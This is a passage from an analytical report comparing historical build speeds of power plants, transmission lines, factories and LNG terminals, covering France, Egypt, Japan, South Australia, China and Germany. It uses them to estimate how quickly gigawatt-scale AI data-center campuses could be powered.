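Each unit took about as long as Siemens' typical block. If the utility had wanted all three units from the start, it could probably have had 3.6 GW about three years after breaking ground, provided its contractor could find enough workers. Five years is therefore too long an estimate for building a very large gas station and too short for a nuclear one. A proper base rate would also count the projects that failed, including the rejected coal plant.

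In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) repeat the five-year figure but expect government backing to change it greatly. They cite Egypt as evidence that builders can add gas capacity much faster.

### France's standard reactors

The French government responded to the 1973 jump in oil prices with a plan to order about 13 GW of nuclear reactors within two years. By 2000 France had built 58 reactors of one basic type, totaling 66 GW. About 50 GW of that joined the grid between 1980 and 1990, an average of nearly 14 MW a day nationwide.

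The construction times below come from *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) and run from the start of construction to first grid connection. The last column is each reactor's capacity divided by its construction time.

| Series | Construction period | Reactors | Capacity of each | Mean construction time | MW per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
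| CP0 | 1971–1979 | 6 | 900 MW | 63 months | 14 |
| CP1 | 1974–1985 | 18 | 900 MW | 65 months | 14 |
| CP2 | 1976–1987 | 10 | 900 MW | 67 months | 13 |
| P4 | 1977–1986 | 8 | 1,300 MW | 78 months | 17 |
| P'4 | 1979–1993 | 12 | 1,300 MW | 90 months | 14 |
| N4 | 1984–1999 | 4 | 1,500 MW | 126 months | 12 |

Repetition didn't make French reactors quicker to build. The 28 reactors of the CP1 and CP2 series took slightly longer on average than the first six, though all three series used nearly the same design. But France built dozens at once without slowing down much. Its reactors took 76 months on average, compared with 108 months for a sample of American reactors that Grubler cites. About three quarters of the French reactors took less than seven years, compared with fewer than 35 percent of the American ones.

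Even so, this was a slow response to an emergency. At the CP1 average, a reactor begun at the start of 1975 would have reached the grid in mid-1980.

France had a single buyer of reactors, the state-owned utility Électricité de France (EDF), which had thousands of engineers and managed construction itself instead of leaving that to the reactor manufacturer. EDF also started from existing designs, using the American company Westinghouse's plants at Beaver Valley and later North Anna as models. The large orders gave the manufacturer, Framatome, a reason to expand, and it had opened two big component factories by 1975.

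When an engineer had a clever idea for a design change, EDF's chief executive, Marcel Boiteux, had it filed away for the next series of reactors, with the instruction that "right now, we change nothing". Ford could not freeze the design of the bomber it built at Willow Run, because the Army kept changing it.

EDF also put several reactors on each site. The 18 CP1 reactors are on four sites, and all 58 reactors are on 19. Grouping them presumably let crews move from one reactor to the next and share cranes, workshops and grid connections.

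*Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, a statistical study of French and American reactors, argues that standardization can help builders in two ways. They can coordinate more easily when few designs are under construction at the same time, and they can learn from similar reactors they have already finished. The steady construction times of the first three French series fit easier coordination better than learning.

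Later series took longer partly because the reactors were bigger. The P4 reactors took about a year more than the 900 MW ones but added more capacity per month of construction. Size doesn't explain the slowdown after that, when two N4 reactors at Chooz took 12 years to reach their first chain reaction. EDF had gradually given in to design changes as the industry replaced Westinghouse's technology with its own, and the N4 was a new French design. Its engineers had put hot and cold pipes together in a way that strained the metal and eventually caused a leak, and its digital control system also caused trouble.

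The government had also lost its reason to hurry. Planners in 1973 had expected France to use 750 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430 billion. In the 1980s the government cut new orders to about two a year, and the industry spread out the remaining work to keep its factories and skilled staff busy. The N4 could therefore probably have been built in less than the 126 months it took. *The effect of economic growth, oil prices* (Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues, 2016) finds a similar pattern in reactor construction more generally. Reactors are built faster when countries expect more economic growth and when oil is expensive.

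Ordering reactors in bulk was a costly commitment. EDF's debt reached about 230 billion francs by the end of the 1980s, and France ended up exporting around a fifth of its nuclear electricity. The inflation-adjusted cost of building each kilowatt of capacity more than tripled between the first and last reactor series.

### Egypt's twelve gas blocks

In June 2015 Egypt, which was badly short of electricity, ordered three 4.8 GW gas-fired power stations from Siemens. Each would be able to produce four times as much power as Abilene is due to use. Siemens had just finished a 650 MW station near Suez in six months, according to Power Progress' *Siemens Committed To Egypt And Middle East*. That plant had four gas turbines and no steam equipment.

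On 25 July 2018, Siemens announced that it had completed the three stations, claiming to have delivered 14.4 GW "in only 27.5 months". The announcement came about 37 months after the contract was signed in June 2015. Siemens didn't say when it started counting, but it can't have been at the signing. That would put completion in autumn 2017, and in January 2017 Siemens still expected to finish in May 2018. Counting back 27.5 months from the announcement gives a start in April 2016, about ten months after the contract, perhaps when the main construction work began.

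The 37-month figure, which counts from the contract, is the safer one to use. By that measure, Egypt still added almost 13 MW a day, or about 4 MW a day at each site. The planned rate for Abilene is 1.6 MW a day, counted from ground-breaking.

The first gigawatts came much sooner. Siemens had connected 4.8 GW by the end of January 2017, 18 months after signing according to Siemens (2017), and more than the 4.4 GW it had promised for the first phase. This power probably came from gas turbines running by themselves. A gas turbine supplies roughly two thirds of a combined-cycle plant's power, so each of Egypt's 24 would produce about 400 MW alone, and 12 would produce 4.8 GW. Crews could then add the steam equipment while Egypt used the electricity.

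Each block had two gas turbines and one steam turbine, and Siemens built all twelve blocks in parallel. Even by the company's own count, the 27.5 months was only slightly shorter than the 30 months it considers typical for one block. The achievement was supplying and installing so much equipment at once, with 24 gas turbines, 12 steam turbines, 36 generators and 24 boilers to recover the exhaust heat. Siemens made the main equipment, and two Egyptian companies, Orascom Construction and Elsewedy Electric, worked with it on the sites.

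More than 20,000 workers took part. If that many had worked full time for all 37 months, at 2,000 hours a year, they would have spent about 8,600 hours per megawatt, less than a quarter of the figure for Portsmouth. Much of the difference must come from the equipment, because a large gas turbine arrives as one machine, whereas Portsmouth's workers had to install and connect thousands of separate compressors and converters.

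The grid connections were not all ready on time. Siemens had energized six substations by July 2018 but did not finish two more of those linking the Burullus station to the national grid until December, according to EnterpriseAM's *Siemens completes key substations in Egypt* (2018). Burullus may therefore have been unable to deliver its full output for five months after its official completion.

Egypt also probably did not need all 14.4 GW to meet new demand. The stations were due to raise the country's generating capacity by 45 percent, and Siemens expected them to save $1.3 billion a year in fuel. Savings on that scale would mostly come from running the new stations in place of older, less efficient ones.

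Siemens didn't say in its announcements how Egypt paid for the stations or secured enough gas, and either could delay a government trying to repeat the project. Waiting for turbines would delay it, because by 2025 manufacturers had so many orders that new combined-cycle plants often couldn't open before 2030 or 2031, according to GridLab (2025).

### Japan after the 2011 earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out about 18.5 GW of generating capacity at TEPCO, the utility that supplies Tokyo. Demand would peak in the summer. Western Japan had power to spare, but its grid runs at 60 hertz and Tokyo's at 50, and the converters between them could carry only about 1 GW.

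*The Japanese Electricity System 15 months After March 11th 2011* (Haarscher, Bruner and colleagues, 2014) describes how TEPCO recovered about 11 GW by mid-July 2011, almost all from power stations that already existed. Repairs at three damaged stations brought back 9.2 GW, and restarting a mothballed station at Yokosuka added about 0.9 GW. According to TEPCO, the first of Yokosuka's units was running on 24 April, 44 days after the earthquake. Running undamaged fossil-fuel plants harder helped even more than these repairs. TEPCO could do this because, as a regional monopoly with few links to its neighbors, it had kept a lot of capacity in reserve.

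New machines made up the rest. TEPCO's *Approach 3* lists 313 turbines and engines at eight power stations, with a total capacity of about 2.84 GW. Six large gas turbines accounted for almost two thirds of that, and the other 307 machines for about 1 GW.

| Equipment | Capacity | In operation | Days after the earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented turbines and diesel units at Hitachinaka and Yokosuka | 203 MW | 1 July 2011 | 112 |
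| First large turbine at Chiba | 334 MW | 28 August 2011 | 170 |
| Second large turbine at Chiba | 334 MW | 9 September 2011 | 182 |
| Third large turbine at Chiba | 334 MW | 10 July 2012 | 487 |

APR Energy, which supplies temporary power plants, provided the 203 MW and flew in five of the turbines (APR Energy, 2025). TEPCO's *Operational Commencement of Unit 3-3 at Chiba Thermal Power Station* (2012) gives the Chiba dates. Thailand's state power company lent gas turbines for two other stations, and South Korea's Hyundai Heavy Industries provided four diesel engines.

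The third Chiba turbine started ten months after the second, though it was the same size and on the same site. Installation alone can't explain a gap that long. Most likely, TEPCO could get two turbines quickly but had to wait for the third.

TEPCO saved time by installing the machines at existing power stations with enough room, fuel and transmission capacity. The government also waived the usual environmental assessment for emergency generators and let utilities postpone inspections of fossil-fuel plants for up to a year. Such waivers would help a developer on an empty site less, because it would still need a gas pipeline and a grid connection.

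Generating more power from fossil fuels added ¥830 billion to TEPCO's costs, and the company announced a 17 percent price rise for large commercial customers. Most of the extra fuel went to existing stations replacing nuclear power, so the emergency machines accounted for only a small part of the added cost.

### South Australia's turbines and battery

South Australia relied heavily on wind power and feared blackouts in the summer of 2017–18. On 1 August 2017 its government announced that it would buy nine General Electric gas turbines, totalling up to 276 MW, through APR Energy, according to Evans (2017). Each turbine travels on large trailers. APR Energy shipped the first one from Slovenia about three months before commissioning in early November, according to its *Standby Power Case Study South Australia* (2018). At least one turbine was therefore ready to leave almost as soon as the government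 announced the purchase.

APR Energy (2017) announced on 13 November that both plants were ready, 104 days after the government's announcement. One was at a closed car factory and the other at a desalination plant.

The turbines were to burn diesel for their first two years, and keeping them supplied would have been hard. Each site would hold about four hours' worth of fuel, and in November an opposition politician asked whether it would then need a full tanker every hour. The energy minister replied that the operator could store enough to run continuously, but he doubted it would ever have to, according to the Parliament of South Australia's *Generators* (2017).

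The politician's estimate was about right:

1. At an efficiency of 39 percent, generating 276 MW takes about 710 MW of heat.
2. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours, so the turbines would burn about 71,000 liters an hour.
3. Split evenly between two sites, that is about 35,000 liters each, or roughly one large tanker.

A 1 GW data center running on the same turbines would need about 6 million liters of diesel a day. Diesel makes sense for a plant that operates only on a few hot afternoons, but a data center that runs around the clock would have to bring in gas.

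The state also chose Tesla to build a 100 MW battery at a wind farm run by the French company Neoen. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised to install it within 100 days or give it to the state for free. Tesla finished 63 days after signing the grid connection agreement, according to The Engineer's *World's biggest battery powers up in South Australia*. But the 100 days only began with that agreement, on 29 September. Tesla had won the bid in July and had already installed half of the battery packs by then, according to Fortune (2017). Counted from the winning bid, the job took between four and five months. The battery could store 129 megawatt-hours, less than a 1 GW campus uses in eight minutes, so it could smooth out a brief disturbance but couldn't replace a power station.

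### What small machines gain and lose

| Project | Size | Clock | Time | Source of equipment | Main shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, CP1 series | 18 reactors of 900 MW | Construction start to grid connection | 65 months each | French factories using an American design | One buyer and a fixed design |
| Egypt | 14.4 GW on three sites | Contract to completion | 37 months | Siemens | Twelve identical blocks in parallel |
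| Japan, first two Chiba turbines | 668 MW | Earthquake to commercial operation | 182 days | New large gas turbines | Existing site and no steam equipment |
| Japan, rented units | 203 MW | Earthquake to full operation | 112 days | Temporary-power supplier, partly by air | Existing sites and portable machines |
| South Australia | 276 MW | Announcement to commissioning | 104 days | General Electric turbines, shipped from Slovenia | Finished machines on trailers |

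Small turbines arrive sooner mainly because a factory can assemble and test the whole machine before shipping it. Suppliers can also keep a few in stock, which they don't do with 1,200 MW blocks. On site, the turbines need foundations, fuel, a transformer and a grid connection.

Leaving out the steam equipment saves a lot of time too. Before a combined-cycle plant can start, crews have to blast steam through the new pipes to clear debris. Three of Florida Power & Light's earlier projects averaged 140 days from that step to commercial operation, longer than South Australia's whole project. At West County the utility cut this to 76 days for the first unit and 38 for the second, partly by training operators on a simulator.

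Gas turbines are less efficient without steam equipment. Alone, Chiba's turbines turned 39 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity. TEPCO later added steam equipment, which raised the efficiency to about 58 percent and each unit's output from 334 to 500 MW on the same fuel, according to TEPCO's *Commercial Operation Commencement of Group 3, Unit 1* (2014). For a campus drawing a steady 1 GW, turbines at the lower efficiency would burn almost 50 percent more gas and emit almost 50 percent more carbon dioxide. TEPCO also added Chiba's equipment for removing nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, during the conversion.

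But Chiba also shows that the choice needn't be permanent. Its first converted unit entered service in April 2014, 32 months after the first turbine started, and the turbines supplied power to Tokyo for part of that time. An AI developer could also start with gas turbines alone and add the steam equipment later, if it leaves enough space.

Very small machines are harder to justify for long-term use. TEPCO's 253 MW at Hitachinaka came from 185 separate turbines and engines, all of which needed maintenance, and the company had retired them by the end of March 2012. At that average size, a gigawatt would take about 730 machines. West County, by contrast, produces 3.6 GW with nine gas turbines and three steam turbines. With many small machines, though, losing one barely reduces output, which helps a data center that can't tolerate interruptions.

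The supply of portable turbines is also limited. A gigawatt would take about 33 of the model South Australia bought. By 2017 APR Energy, which called itself the world's leading provider of such turbines, had installed a total of about 4,200 MW. A single gigawatt campus would have needed almost a quarter of that.

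## Chinese industrial build-outs since 2000

In 2025 China added more generating capacity every three days than APR Energy had installed in its whole history by 2017.

Most of the evidence suggests that China reached totals like this by building many power plants at once, each at an ordinary speed, although the totals have given it a reputation for building plants exceptionally fast. The difference matters for AI because a company that wants one campus quickly gains little from a method that only works for hundreds of projects.

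### How much China adds

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). Additions then slowed sharply. 林's *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉* (2026) reports 250 GW for the first nine months of 2026, citing the China Electricity Council, an industry body.

| Period | Total | Solar | Wind | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
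| 2025 | 543 GW | 315 GW | 119 GW | 109 GW |
| January–September 2026 | 250 GW | 111 GW | About 59 GW | About 80 GW |

The 2026 solar figure comes from *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). The comparison with early 2025 exaggerates the fall, because developers were then rushing to finish projects before a less generous pricing system began that June. The China Electricity Council expects more than 350 GW of new generating capacity of all types in 2026, according to 每日经济新闻's *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦* (2026). That would still be about a third less than in 2025.

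Coal made up most of the rest in 2025. Chinese companies opened 78 GW of coal plants that year, the most in a decade (Qin, Shearer and Schaepe, 2026, *Built to peak*), and another 30 GW in the first half of 2026 (Qin and Shearer, 2026, *Built for backup, contracted to run*). Nuclear power added only 1.1 GW in 2025.

Most of the new capacity is wind and solar, which produce far less than their rating on average. Figures that Qin and Shearer give for the first half of 2026 allow an estimate of how much less:

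1. Electricity use grew by 258 billion kilowatt-hours, or 5.3 percent, so the total was about 5,130 billion.
2. Wind and solar supplied the equivalent of 24.6 percent of that, or about 1,260 billion.
3. The half-year had 4,344 hours, so they averaged about 290 GW.
4. Their rated capacity was roughly 1,900 GW, which makes the average about 15 percent of the rating.

At that rate, the 434 GW of wind and solar that China added in 2025 produces about 65 GW on average. This is much less than 543 GW, but it could still run more than 50 campuses the size of Abilene if the power reached them when they needed it.

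### How long one plant takes

There seems to be no published average construction time for Chinese coal plants, but it can be estimated from the capacity under construction. Builders started more than 97 GW in 2024, according to Carbon Brief, then 83 GW in 2025 and 25.4 GW in the first half of 2026, or about 205 GW in 30 months. At the end of June 2026, 204 GW was under construction, which suggests that plants take about 30 months to build.

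If plants finish in the order they start, the plants still unfinished in June 2026 were those begun since January 2024, so a plant that opened that month had taken about 30 months to build. A typical plant may take somewhat less, because stalled projects can stay in the unfinished total for years.

Build times are longer when counted from the permit. Officials permitted 102 GW of coal plants in 2022 and 106 GW in 2023, according to CREA and GEM (2024), two research groups that track coal projects. Most plants that opened in 2026 were permitted in those two years, so they took between two and four and a half years from permit to operation.

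Nuclear reactors take longer to build. Those that China finished between 2012 and 2021 took six years on average, compared with about nine worldwide, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026). More recent Chinese reactors have taken five to seven years.

China's ultra-high-voltage lines carry power from western deserts and dams to eastern cities at 800,000 volts or more. The line from Qinghai to Henan, which is about 1,600 kilometers long and can carry 8 GW, took just over two years to build. The longest line, from Xinjiang to Anhui, is twice as long and took more than three and a half years.

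| Project | Clock | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plant | Construction start to operation | About 30 months |
| Reactor | Average construction time | About 72 months |
| Qinghai–Henan line | November 2018 to December 2020 | 25 months |
| Xinjiang–Anhui line | January 2016 to September 2019 | 44 months |

Of these Chinese projects, only the transmission lines were built much faster than similar projects in other countries. *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy report by the American AI developer Anthropic, says that new transmission lines in the United States have taken more than ten years on average since 2005. However, most of that time is spent getting approvals, which the Chinese figures exclude.

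France built its 900 MW reactors in about 65 months each in the 1970s and 1980s, slightly faster than China's average. But the 36 reactors now under construction in China are larger, averaging 1,080 MW. If each takes six years, it will add about 15 MW of capacity per month of construction, compared with 14 MW for the French reactors.

Chinese builders take about as long to build a coal plant as the TVA took to start the first unit at Shawnee, but their job is harder because a large modern unit is 1 GW, while Shawnee's were about 134 MW each. A station with two 1 GW units, finished in 30 months, adds about 2.2 MW a day, compared with the 1.6 MW a day planned for Abilene.

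China builds somewhat faster than most countries and on a far larger scale. In 2025 it opened 52 coal units of 1 GW or more, an average of one a week.

### Four gigawatt-scale sites

In Qinghai, on the Tibetan plateau, a state power company built a 2.2 GW solar plant in under a year, from late 2019 to September 2020. That is about 7 MW of capacity a day. At a 15 percent capacity factor, it is about 1.1 MW of average output a day, or a little more at such a sunny site. This is about the pace of Colossus 1, though a data center also needs power at night.

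The solar plant took less time to build than the Qinghai–Henan transmission line it was meant to supply, and the grid company had started the line a year earlier. If both had started together, the plant would have been finished more than a year before the full line. Planners could avoid this gap because the state controlled both the grid company and the plant's developer, and had decided on the line first.

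Developers often add coal-fired units at existing power stations. Guangdong Electric Power announced that it had started building two 1 GW units at Shanwei and planned to open them in 2025, according to Enerdata's *China begins construction of two 1 GW USC coal-fired power units*. The notice cites figures for the end of 2023, so the plan allowed less than two years from the announcement. Shanwei already had four units totaling 2,520 MW. The new units could presumably use the existing coal dock, roads and grid connection, which a developer would have to build at a new site.

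The Zhejiang Petrochemical complex is on an island near Ningbo, partly on land reclaimed from the sea. It refines crude oil and turns much of it into the raw materials for plastics and polyester.

| Date | Stage | Time since main construction began |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2017 | Main construction begins | – |
| May 2019 | First crude oil unit starts | About 22 months |
| End of 2019 | First phase complete, at 400,000 barrels a day | About 30 months |
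| January 2022 | Second phase complete, at 800,000 barrels a day | About 4½ years |

The complex is hard to compare with a data center because a refinery runs mostly on heat. Each phase processes 400,000 barrels of oil a day, which contain about 28 GW of chemical energy. Refineries typically use 5 to 10 percent of that to run themselves, so each phase probably needs 1.4 to 2.8 GW of heat. The owners opened the complex in stages, as the builders of K-25 and Portsmouth had, and the second phase largely repeated the first. The 30 months exclude reclamation and planning, which had begun years earlier.

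Aluminum companies often saved time by building first and seeking approval later. Weiqiao, a private company in Shandong, became one of the world's largest aluminum producers by building its own coal power stations beside its smelters and connecting them with its own power lines. In 2017 the authorities made it close 2.68 million tonnes a year of smelting capacity that had never received proper approval. A modern smelter uses about 13,500 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so that capacity would draw about 4.1 GW, five times what Arvida needed during the war.

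### Tesla in Shanghai

Tesla's Shanghai car factory draws far less than a gigawatt of power, but it is one of the best examples of how much a determined local government can help a single project.

| Date | Stage | Time since the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Tesla and the Shanghai government sign an agreement | – |
| October 2018 | Tesla acquires the right to use 86 hectares of land | 3 months |
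| January 2019 | Ground-breaking ceremony | 6 months |
| March 2019 | Chinese banks agree to lend up to 3.5 billion yuan | 8 months |
| October 2019 | Trial production is under way | 15 months |
| 30 December 2019 | First cars go to Tesla employees | Almost 18 months |

The factory is known for making its first deliveries less than a year after the ceremony. The full timeline of 18 months is still very fast.

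Shanghai issued construction permits in stages, so crews could start work on one part of the factory while Tesla was still preparing drawings and applications for others. The slowest document delayed only the part it covered, instead of the whole site as in a normal sequence. Tesla did not get permission to manufacture cars until October 2019, when the industry ministry added it to the list of approved manufacturers. By then the factory was nearly ready to start production.

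Starting construction before every permit is issued is a form of fast-tracking and carries a similar risk. If officials had refused a later permit, Tesla would have been left with part of a factory. The company could accept that risk because the city plainly wanted the project to succeed. The risk would be much greater for a developer with the same permits who faced a hostile council or a lawsuit.

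The banks lent on similar confidence. The March loan was short-term money to keep construction moving, and a larger one of about 10 billion yuan followed in December. Under its land agreement with the Shanghai government, Tesla had to invest 14.08 billion yuan in the factory within five years and pay 2.23 billion yuan a year in taxes from the end of 2023. If it failed, it would have to return the land.

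Tesla also had an advantage unrelated to China, because it already made the Model 3 in California. After a painful start there, it understood the production line and could install a simpler version in Shanghai. Ford had no such experience with the bomber it built at Willow Run. By the end of 2019, Tesla had shown that the Shanghai factory could make about 3,000 cars a week.

### Ten days in Wuhan

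The 1,000-bed Huoshenshan hospital in Wuhan went up even faster. Work began on the night of 23 January 2020, early in the Covid-19 outbreak, and the builders handed over the hospital on 2 February. Thousands of workers in shifts laid a concrete base and fitted together prefabricated rooms. The designers adapted plans from a hospital that Beijing had built in a week during the 2003 SARS outbreak.

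The hospital shows only that the shell of an AI campus can be built quickly. It was one or two stories high, used mostly rooms that were already in stock, and needed ordinary amounts of power. A data hall needs transformers, chillers and chips that nobody keeps in stock. At Portsmouth, the equipment had already taken twice as long as the walls.

### Why China can build so many at once

China's reactor builders rarely have to start from scratch. The Energy Information Administration cites standard methods for managing reactor design, licensing and construction, and orders in batches of six to ten. Chinese factories make most of the main components, and the overall approach is similar to France's.

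Steady orders also keep crews together, so China did not have to train a new workforce for those 52 large units in 2025. A team that finishes one coal unit can move to the next, whereas an American contractor may have to recruit a crew for each project and disband it afterwards.

The same orders keep China's power-equipment factories open. Three big groups, in Shanghai, Harbin and Sichuan, make most of the country's steam turbines and generators, and China also has a large transformer industry. In the United States, lead times for transformers and circuit breakers can reach about three years, according to Anthropic. China permitted 8.6 GW of coal power in the first half of 2026, 63 percent less than a year earlier, so its turbine factories may soon have even more spare capacity for other customers. Large gas turbines, which many American AI developers want most, are an exception because Chinese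 manufacturers have long depended on foreign designs for them.

Chinese construction permits typically take three to six months, according to Anthropic, which thinks looser standards are one reason for the speed. An executive at Huadian, a state-owned power company, boasted of getting the permits for a 4,000 MW coal plant within 63 days of taking over the project.

Provincial governments can approve coal plants themselves, within national plans, and they have strong reasons to do so. Construction immediately raises local output, and growth has long helped officials win promotion. The state owns urban land and can requisition farmland, so officials can assign a site without negotiating a price with each owner. State banks then lend to state companies that they expect the government to rescue if necessary.

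Coal plants also have some protection if customers don't need their power. Qin and Shearer calculate that, from 2026, each gigawatt of eligible capacity receives at least 165 million yuan a year just for being available. Generators are expected to sell 60 to 70 percent of the previous year's output in advance through annual contracts. The Ohio utilities that powered Portsmouth had a similar guarantee in their 25-year contract, but it came from a single customer that had asked for the power. In China, industrial and commercial consumers as a whole pay the capacity charge, whether or not they need another coal plant.

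### What the build-out has cost

China's coal plants ran for an average of 1,998 full-power-equivalent hours in the first half of 2026, or 46 percent of the time. If all the plants now permitted or under construction open and coal generation stays flat, that share will fall to about 42 percent by 2030. Qin and Shearer work for CREA and GEM, which both want a faster move away from coal, but official figures also show power plants running less. Average use across all types of power plant was 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). Part of that fall comes from the large amount of new solar, which normally runs for fewer hours than coal.

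A coal plant that supplies power on windless winter evenings is useful even if it sits idle for half the year. But Qin and colleagues argue that China mostly built plants poorly suited to this backup role. Units of 1 GW or more run efficiently at steady output but are poor at reducing it when solar generation rises.

They also trace the surge in coal plants to power shortages in 2021 and 2022, which they think came more from an inflexible grid than from a lack of power stations. The shortages had passed by the time the plants opened. In 2025, when many of them started up, wind and solar met 94 percent of the growth in demand and coal generation fell by 1 percent. A crash program commits a country to a forecast that can prove wrong within two or three years. France made the same kind of mistake with its reactors.

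Consumers' bills depend on how much coal capacity their province has. In Henan the capacity charge adds about 0.036 yuan per kilowatt-hour, seven times as much as in Qinghai, although Qinghai's plants do more to balance wind and solar. Companies have suffered too, with more than half of the country's coal plants losing money in 2020.

Much of the new wind and solar power goes to waste as well. Qin and Shearer estimate that the grid failed to use 360 billion kilowatt-hours of it in the first half of 2026, including waste that official figures leave out. That averages about 83 GW, more than the wind and solar capacity added in 2025 should produce. Most of the worst-affected provinces are in the north and west, far from the big cities. China has also been building power lines quickly, adding 47,529 kilometers of high-voltage lines in 2025 (丁, 孙 and 杨, 2026, *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*), but evidently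 not quickly enough or not in the right places.

Rushed construction has also killed people. In November 2016, a work platform collapsed inside a half-built cooling tower at the Fengcheng power station in Jiangxi province, killing 73 people. The owner was adding two 1 GW coal units at the site. Investigators found that workers had removed the molds around the concrete before it was strong enough, and that managers had shortened the schedule without checking whether that was safe. Concrete hardens more slowly in cold weather, and adding workers does not speed it up.

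The Three Gorges dam displaced the most people, about 1.3 million, to make way for its reservoir. They had little power to refuse, which removed one common source of delay and left them with much of the burden. Chinese megaprojects can still be slow. The dam's main power plant took from 1994 to 2012 to build and equip, although the first generators started in 2003.

### What others could copy

Qin and Shearer call the coal program a warning about lock-in and reject it as a template for energy security. They have a good case about the choice of plant, but other countries can still learn from how China builds, since the same practices would work for better-chosen projects.

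Anthropic says that the United States should not adopt China's approach to permitting, but uses the contrast to argue for faster US approvals. Its main reason is that nearly all permits must be obtained before construction starts, so approval time adds to building time. The company expects a gigawatt-scale data center to take up to two years to build. If approvals take another two years, as many do, they account for half of the total. Cutting them to the three to six months they take in China would save about a year and a half, even if construction went no faster.

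Staged permits like Tesla's look easier to copy than looser standards because the government doesn't have to waive any rules. It only has to decide on the foundations before it sees the plans for the rest of the building. Staged permits would work best at sites that already have industrial zoning and few neighbors, where the government is unlikely to refuse a later permit.

Ordering in batches should also work outside China, since France, a democracy, did it. It needs one large buyer, or several that agree on a design.

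Chinese officials are still looking for a repeatable method for data centers. One favored approach, still experimental even in China, is to run a private line from a wind or solar farm directly to the computing site. Local governments had approved 12 such projects for computing by the end of September 2026, and the energy administration wanted to turn the best into models for other regions, according to *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势* (王, 2026). The 12 projects are a small start, since the administration expects computing to use 800 billion kilowatt-hours a year by 2030, an average of about 91 GW.

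The industry China has built through decades of steady orders is the hardest thing for other countries to copy. A government can change a permit rule in weeks, but it can't produce a transformer factory or 10,000 experienced pipe welders that quickly. Buying equipment from China would be the quickest way to use China's spare capacity. Anthropic warns against depending on Chinese equipment, because a foreign government could cut off supplies in a dispute, and inspectors have found hidden communication devices in some Chinese-made power equipment.

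## Liquefied natural gas terminals, 2019–2026

Germany and the United States have both built large gas terminals unusually fast since 2019, without China's steady stream of orders. Germany did it by changing its permitting law and renting a ship. In Louisiana, Venture Global did it by ordering dozens of small, identical machines from a factory.

Natural gas turns liquid at about −162°C and shrinks to one six-hundredth of its volume, which makes it practical to ship across oceans as liquefied natural gas (LNG). An import terminal stores the liquid and warms it back into gas. A specially equipped ship can do both jobs, so the builders may need only a berth and a pipeline. An export terminal is a large factory whose production lines, called trains, clean the gas and chill it into a liquid. The trains need a great deal of power, and the smaller of Venture Global's two working terminals has its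 own 620 MW power station.

### Wilhelmshaven in ten months

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that Germany would build LNG import terminals at Wilhelmshaven and Brunsbüttel, on its North Sea coast. The country had none at the time. Most of the dates below come from *First German LNG Terminal to Open in Wilhelmshaven* (2022), by the port authority Niedersachsen Ports.

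| Date in 2022 | Stage | Time since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Scholz announces the terminals | – |
| 5 May | Crews drive the first pile | Just over 2 months |
| 24 May | LNG Acceleration Act | Almost 3 months |
| July | Government charters the ship | About 5 months |
| August | Crews start laying the pipeline | About 6 months |
| Mid-November | Crews finish the jetty | 8½ months |
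| 15 December | Ship arrives | 9½ months |
| 21 December | First gas enters the German grid | Almost 10 months |

LNG Prime's *Germany’s first LNG jetty completed in Wilhelmshaven* reports that the jetty took 194 days, which matches the time from the first pile to mid-November. This excludes the two months of preparation and the final month of connecting the ship. First gas came 297 days after Scholz's announcement.

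The Wilhelmshaven terminal sent out about 4 million cubic meters of gas on its first day, according to S&P Global's *First LNG regasified at Wilhelmshaven sent out into German grid* (2022). Its planned 5 billion cubic meters a year would require an average of almost 14 million a day. It supplied about 4 billion in its first year, or four fifths of the plan. At the planned rate, the gas would carry nearly 6 GW of heat energy, but the terminal itself would use little of it.

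The crews added a docking platform and dolphins (freestanding structures that ships rest against or tie up to) to an existing cargo-handling facility. They drove 194 piles and installed about 14,000 tonnes of steel. Nine precast concrete sections arrived by sea. The pipeline company OGE built a 26-kilometer pipeline connecting the terminal to the national network. About 1,000 people worked on the project, far fewer than on any of the gigawatt-scale plants described so far.

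The most complicated equipment came with the ship, the *Höegh Esperanza*, which can store 170,000 cubic meters of LNG and turn it back into gas. The German government chartered it for ten years from the Norwegian company Höegh LNG. An onshore terminal would have needed insulated storage tanks and a regasification plant, which would almost certainly have taken longer than ten months to build.

Chartering the ship saved time, much as S-50 did by using boilers already being built for K-25. This approach requires someone to have a suitable ship to spare. An AI company can rent existing data halls, but no idle gigawatt campus is available to rent.

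### What the LNG Acceleration Act changed

The Act applied only to terminals and pipelines at sites it named. The rules below come from the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Beschleunigung des Einsatzes verflüssigten Erdgases* (2022), as amended in July 2023.

- **Environmental assessment:** Authorities had to skip the environmental impact assessment for floating terminals, jetties and connecting pipelines if quick approval could help to prevent or overcome a gas shortage. Land-based terminals still needed one.
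- **Public consultation:** For most projects without an assessment, authorities displayed the plans for one week and accepted objections for one more. They could choose whether to hold a hearing. They also had to publish the draft decision for four days.
- **Early start:** Authorities could let work begin on a floating terminal before the application was complete or the public had seen it, if they expected to approve the project.
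- **Nature protection:** Authorities could wait up to two years after approval to decide how the developer should make up for environmental damage. The developer then had three more years to start.
- **Purchasing:** Public buyers could treat contracts as extremely urgent, and could negotiate with a single company if no other could deliver in time.
- **Lawsuits:** Cases went straight to the Federal Administrative Court, whose decision was final. Suing did not stop the work, and opponents had only a month to ask the court to halt it.

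The Act mostly changed procedures. Germany's economy ministry stressed that the requirements of environmental, nature conservation and water law still applied (BMWK, 2023). The companies at Wilhelmshaven produced more than 3,500 pages of application documents.

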